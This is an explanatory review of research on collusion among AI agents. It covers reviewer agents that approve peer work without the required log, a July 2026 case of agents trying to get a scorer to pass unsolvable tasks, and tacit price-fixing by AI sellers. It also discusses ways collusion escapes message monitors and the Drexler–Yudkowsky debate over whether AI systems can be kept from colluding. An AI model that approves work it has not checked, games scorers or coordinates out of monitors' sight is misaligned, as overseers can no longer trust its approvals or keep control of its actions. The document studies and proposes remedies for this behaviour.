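An agent may accept only after receiving its peer's complete log, with nothing cut or summarised. But each agent can send only five messages of 200 characters, or about 1,000 characters in all, and logs usually run to between 3,000 and 17,000. The complete log therefore never arrives, so under the rule the agent must reject. Shi and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept anyway.

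### Why accepting pays

Suppose the peer's work is correct with probability p. An agent that hasn't seen the log earns an average of 10p points from its verdict if it accepts and 10(1 − p) if it rejects, so accepting earns more whenever p is above one half. The model that Luo and colleagues trained initially solved about 87% of its tasks, so accepting earned an average of about 8.7 points and rejecting about 1.3. The peer's verdict doesn't affect this comparison, so an agent earns more by accepting even if its peer keeps rejecting.

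A designer could try to fix this by penalising agents for accepting wrong work. Luo and colleagues calculate how large the penalty must be when a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting wrong work costs an extra λ:

average for accepting = p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

average for rejecting = (1 − p) − p

Rejecting pays more only if λ is greater than (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

| How often the peer is right | Penalty needed |
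|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The penalty has to grow because a more competent peer makes fewer mistakes that the designer can punish, while a reviewer that follows the rule gives up more reward. A penalty that works today may therefore be too small after the agents' next upgrade.

A penalty for accepting work without the log, whether or not the work is wrong, avoids this problem. On the game's scale, the penalty must exceed 20p − 10 points, where p is the probability that the peer is right. This threshold is 7.4 points for a peer that is right 87% of the time, and it is never more than 10. Enforcing the penalty only requires checking whether the log arrived, which simple software can do.

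### How agents come to accept

Luo and colleagues compared ten models from Shi and colleagues' study on ten sequences of tasks. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The five models best at their own tasks averaged 77%, and the other five averaged 49%. This fits an incentive that grows with competence, but ten models are too few to establish that, and the most collusive model was among the less accurate ones.

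Agents follow the rule at first and then learn from the feedback. After rejecting a peer's work and being told it was in fact correct, an agent often writes itself a note that loosens the rule. One agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". In the original study, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note of this kind before they first accepted without the log. After such a note, agents that had been rejecting accepted in the next episode 64% of the time, compared with 11% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97% and 0%.

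The agents learn this from accurate feedback. In Luo and colleagues' own runs, an untrained agent first accepted without the log after being told of two wrong rejections, on average, and every agent had done so at least once by the sixth episode.

### Trying to stop it

Cahyono let pairs of agents play until both had accepted in the same episode twice, then saved their memories. He resumed each saved history several times, changing one thing each time, to compare results for the same pair. He used 15 histories for each of three models, with code-checking tasks and an even tighter limit of two 200-character messages. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next four or five episodes.

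| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
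| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents needed the reward to start colluding but not to continue. Pairs that never received a reward didn't collude in any of their ten episodes. Most pairs that had already started colluding continued even though every episode began with a notice that rewards had ended. They weren't simply repeating past verdicts, because when Cahyono changed the rule to allow summaries as evidence, agents that had mostly been rejecting accepted in 88 of their 90 first verdicts.

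Because the penalty applied to every acceptance made without the log, it was large enough that rejecting scored higher on average, but the agents would have had difficulty noticing this. Suppose each agent is penalized only for its own acceptances and both agents' work is correct. If both accept, each earns 10 + 10 − 10 = 10 points. An agent that rejects while its peer accepts also earns 10, because it avoids the penalty but gets its own verdict wrong. Rejecting scores higher than accepting only when the peer's work is wrong. Both agents would also lose points by returning to the rule together. If each agent's work is right 87% of the time, each averages 7.4 points when both accept and 2.6 when both reject.

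An audit message that named the violation worked much better than the penalty alone on GPT-6-Luna but had only a small effect on the other two models.

When the reward had also ended, replacing one agent stopped mutual acceptance because the new agent never accepted unverified work. But the agent that stayed didn't return to the rule and still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner made no difference.

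When the reward continued, the newcomer also learned to accept. With GPT-6-Luna, the new pair accepted together twice within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs in which both agents started afresh. With Gemini, this happened in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both started afresh. With DeepSeek, it happened in every run under both conditions.

Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion for all three models, but deleting only part of the record often didn't. Removing the past messages ended it for GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45% for Gemini and had no effect on DeepSeek. In a small test with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono let the agents remember only their last five episodes after the reward stopped. Collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and by the fifth episode no agent was accepting.

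The most effective change was to remove the cause of the collusion by telling the agents that they could now send complete logs. When Cahyono did this and then planted faults in one agent's work, agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases, and agents with wiped memories never accepted it. Unlike a memory wipe, this change let the agents keep everything else they had learned.

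These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, since Cahyono studied only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. The type of task matters too. When five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, they colluded in only 1 of 25 episodes after being told that the reward had ended.

### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

Luo and colleagues left the game and its feedback unchanged but trained the model with a different reward, which depends on whether the reviewer had the evidence:

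| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log arrived, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

If the peer hasn't sent the log, an agent always earns more by rejecting, however accurate the peer is. A correct verdict based on the log earns 1, so rejecting everything isn't the best strategy. A program searches the peer's messages for the log's text to determine whether it arrived, so no language model has to judge the evidence.

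The training also rewards an agent's messages according to the verdicts they lead to, its private notes according to its own next verdict, and its work on its own task according to whether the answer is right. After four rounds of training without this last reward, agents solved 80.8% of their tasks, compared with 86.7% when it was included. Their collusion rate was 25.0% without it and 8.3% with it.

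The full training took 192 interactions of six episodes each. Luo and colleagues then tested the model, Qwen3.6-27B, on new tasks over ten episodes.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accept without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Acceptance rate when the complete log arrives | 92.0% | 92.3% |

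The last row comes from a version of the game in which agents could send the whole log, and the figures for tasks solved cover both versions. The difference in tasks solved is well within the margin of error, but a drop of up to five percentage points would also fall within it. The training still worked when Luo and colleagues reworded the rule or halved or doubled the message limit. In those tests, both agents accepted in at most 1.7% of episodes, compared with 40% to 52% for the untrained model.

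Two trained agents might do well only because neither prompts the other to break the rule. Luo and colleagues therefore paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, and the untrained agent did so in 69.0%. So training one agent prevents most mutual approval, but the untrained agent still usually approves its partner's work without checking it.

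The trained agents still received messages that their rejections were wrong, more than three times as often as untrained agents did, because they rejected more. They wrote notes loosening the rule after 32% of these messages, compared with 78% before training. They also rarely acted on such notes. After writing one, they accepted without the log in the next episode 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training.

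The method applies only when something outside the agents' control can check that the evidence arrived. Luo and colleagues give the example of approving code only after it passes its tests. They exclude rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess, which is where designers most need peer review. Agents might also forge evidence, so they suggest signed records of what each tool returned, or logs that nobody can edit afterwards.

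When agents can't send the log, following the rule leads them to reject correct work. The reported rates imply that the trained agents rejected 164 of 174 correct pieces. A reviewer that rejects nearly everything is reliable but not very useful, so a designer who can make the log available should do that first.

### Is it collusion or sensible adaptation?

These agents are arguably not colluding. They face a rule that nobody can satisfy while doing useful reviews, and they are repeatedly told that following it produces wrong verdicts. A human reviewer in that position might well start accepting summaries. Cahyono largely agrees about how the behaviour starts, calling it a reasonable adaptation, but he considers it a problem that the agents continue after the reward has ended and with new partners.

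Cahyono's further tests with GPT-6-Luna support a fairly innocent explanation of the collusion. An auditor asked agents whether the complete log had arrived, and a truthful "no" would lose their partner 10 points. Colluding agents had accepted the work in 50 of 60 verdicts, yet they told the auditor the truth all 60 times. They accepted work in only 2 of 27 cases when the partner admitted that it might be wrong and asked for a favour. When Cahyono replaced the rule with one the agents could satisfy, they followed it.

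Most pairs also began without agreeing on anything. Cahyono found explicit agreements in 5 of the 15 Gemini histories, 4 of the 15 DeepSeek histories and none of the GPT-6-Luna histories. The agents don't need to coordinate because each gains by accepting whatever its partner does, which also explains why replacing one of them achieved so little.

But the agents didn't replace the rule with good judgement. Luo and colleagues' figures imply that, before training, agents accepted 21 of 26 wrong pieces of work and 124 of 174 correct ones, so they caught mistakes no better than if they had accepted the same number of pieces at random. The impossibility of following the rule also doesn't fully explain why they broke it. In the version where agents could send the whole log, untrained agents still accepted without it in 47.5% of verdicts, or 35% if a log counts as received despite small changes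 in formatting. Their instructions had told them to maximise their reward "while complying with the current verdict policy".

"Unsupported approval" is probably a better name than "collusion" for most of this behaviour. The harm is the same under either name, because anyone who relies on the approvals will assume that a reviewer checked the work. But the name affects the choice of remedy, because keeping the two agents apart or forbidding secret agreements would not remove each agent's own reason to accept the other's work.

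### Measuring collusion by the damage to a shared task

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, define collusion by its effect on a task that all the agents are supposed to do together. They gave teams of agents jobs such as scheduling hospital patients, dividing up software work and arranging meetings. Each job has a joint score that the researchers can calculate, so they can measure what a coalition costs the team:

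damage = joint score in normal operation − joint score with the coalition's choices

They also measure whether the coalition's members do better than the other agents. An agent's regret is how many more points it could have earned by changing only its own choice. If two colluding agents have an average regret of 1 and the others have an average of 4, the coalition has an advantage of 3.

Under the damage measure, mutual acceptance in the joint-task game would not count as collusion if the joint score were the game's own points, because at 87% accuracy each agent averages 17.4 points when both accept and 2.6 when both follow the rule. It would count as collusion only if the designer also penalized unverified approvals in the joint score. The measure therefore depends on a joint score that captures everything the designer wants, and such a score is often unavailable for tasks that need peer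 review.

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models in teams where two members had a private channel. In one condition the pair had ordinary instructions, and in the other the researchers told them to maximise their combined reward. A separate language model rated how collusive the pair's messages looked, from 0 to 5.

| | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
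| Models whose messages looked more collusive by at least one point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The result for ordinary instructions is weak evidence that a private channel leads agents to collude. If the channel made no difference and each model were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, at least 11 of 19 models would show a gain about a third of the time, and at least 15 would do so only about 1% of the time.

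Nakamura and colleagues also describe "collusion on paper", in which agents plan in their messages to collude but often don't carry out the plan. Across the 19 models, more collusive messages were associated with slightly smaller advantages, if anything. A monitor that reads only messages would therefore raise false alarms and could miss pairs that gain an advantage while their messages seem harmless.

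Some plans fail because the coalition has too little control. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent distributing supplies could do much more damage than coalitions made up only of departments. Others fail because the members compete with each other. When agents dividing up software work claimed authority or traded favours to get the jobs they wanted, they sometimes more than doubled their own losses because they all competed for the same job.

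Monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both significantly reduced collusion. The experiments don't show how much secrecy itself matters, because the private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate. Most teams also consisted of copies of one model. Each task required only one round of decisions, so agents had no time to develop habits like those in the joint-task game.

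Agents have also coordinated against a scorer outside such experiments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other during an internal evaluation worked together to try to make its scorer pass unsolvable tasks.

### Whether many AI systems can be kept from colluding

If capable AI systems inevitably collude, peer review can't make any of them more trustworthy. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that designers can readily prevent it, even among systems far more capable than people. He later restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which lists the conditions that help or hinder collusion:

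| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents |
| The plan works even if some agents refuse | One refusal ruins the plan |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposing goals |
| Free communication | Limited communication |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | One-off decisions with little visibility |
| Everyone knows the situation | Agents lack shared knowledge of the situation |

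Drexler adds that designers have ordinary reasons to choose the second column. They would want several systems to propose competing answers and other systems to look for faults. They would also get more stable results by giving a fixed model each problem separately, with no memory of earlier ones. Deception would then require every critic to stay silent.

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, argues that using AI systems to check each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code. In his example, a system that secretly wants to make staples designs a machine, and another that secretly wants to make paperclips checks the design. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify the commitment, both gain by cooperating, even if the designer doesn't know what the checker wants.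 Yudkowsky concludes that a group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as one agent.

Verified commitments would remove the incentive to betray that weakens most pacts. The two debaters in the previous section, for example, could each win a single debate by breaking their pact and telling the truth. If each could verify that the other would lie only if it lied too, neither could gain by betrayal, and even a tiny benefit from a wrong verdict would be enough to keep both in the pact.

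Drexler says his argument doesn't assume any limit on intelligence. He and Yudkowsky disagree more about whether each system would decide independently. Suppose ten critics each have an 80% chance of joining a deception. All ten join only 11% of the time if they decide independently, but 80% of the time if they are copies that always decide alike or can predict each other well enough to make the same choice. Drexler's conditions aim to keep the critics' decisions separate, while Yudkowsky expects capable systems to coordinate them anyway by reasoning alone.

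Cahyono's experiments support part of Drexler's list. Collusion depended on the agents' memory of earlier episodes, and it ended when he wiped that memory. But this is a serious loss on long projects, where agents need to remember what they have done. Limited communication had the opposite effect to the one Drexler expects, because the message limit made the rule impossible to follow. Designers who limit agents' messages to each other therefore need to leave room for the evidence that reviewers require.

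Using different models helped little in the same game. When Cahyono replaced one colluding agent with a different model while the reward continued, the pair resumed colluding within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Fresh pairs with the same mix of models started colluding that quickly in 38 of 90. This is a limited test of Drexler's argument because his proposal also relies on opposing goals, and the two models had the same incentive to accept.

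Experiments with AI sellers are a better test because each seller can gain by undercutting the others. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four sellers set prices for 200 periods without communicating. If all four charged the monopoly price, each earned 0.20 per period. A seller that undercut the others could earn 0.34, while reducing each rival's profit to 0.08.

Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies. Four copies of Claude captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, four copies of Gemini 72% and four copies of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT captured none, but only because they set prices too high. Combining two models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Pairs that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini started with high prices and the others followed. Only the market with one model from each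 company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

Other pricing studies had similar results. Lee cites work by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs from the same company. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), by Keppo and colleagues, a 32B model paired with a 14B one raised prices more slowly than two equal models, but by nearly as much in the end. Collusion weakened when there were more sellers, and when some sellers put less weight on future profits than others. So the number of agents and differences in their objectives seem to matter more than who built them.

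None of these experiments let agents read each other's code or make verifiable commitments, so they don't test Yudkowsky's mechanism directly. Copies of one model come closest, because each can predict what the other will do by considering what it would do itself. Cahyono cites a 2026 study by Aharon and colleagues in which models from the same family were more likely to settle on the same choice when they couldn't communicate. Two copies might therefore agree on which mistakes to overlook without exchanging a message, in which case monitoring their communications wouldn't reveal the collusion.
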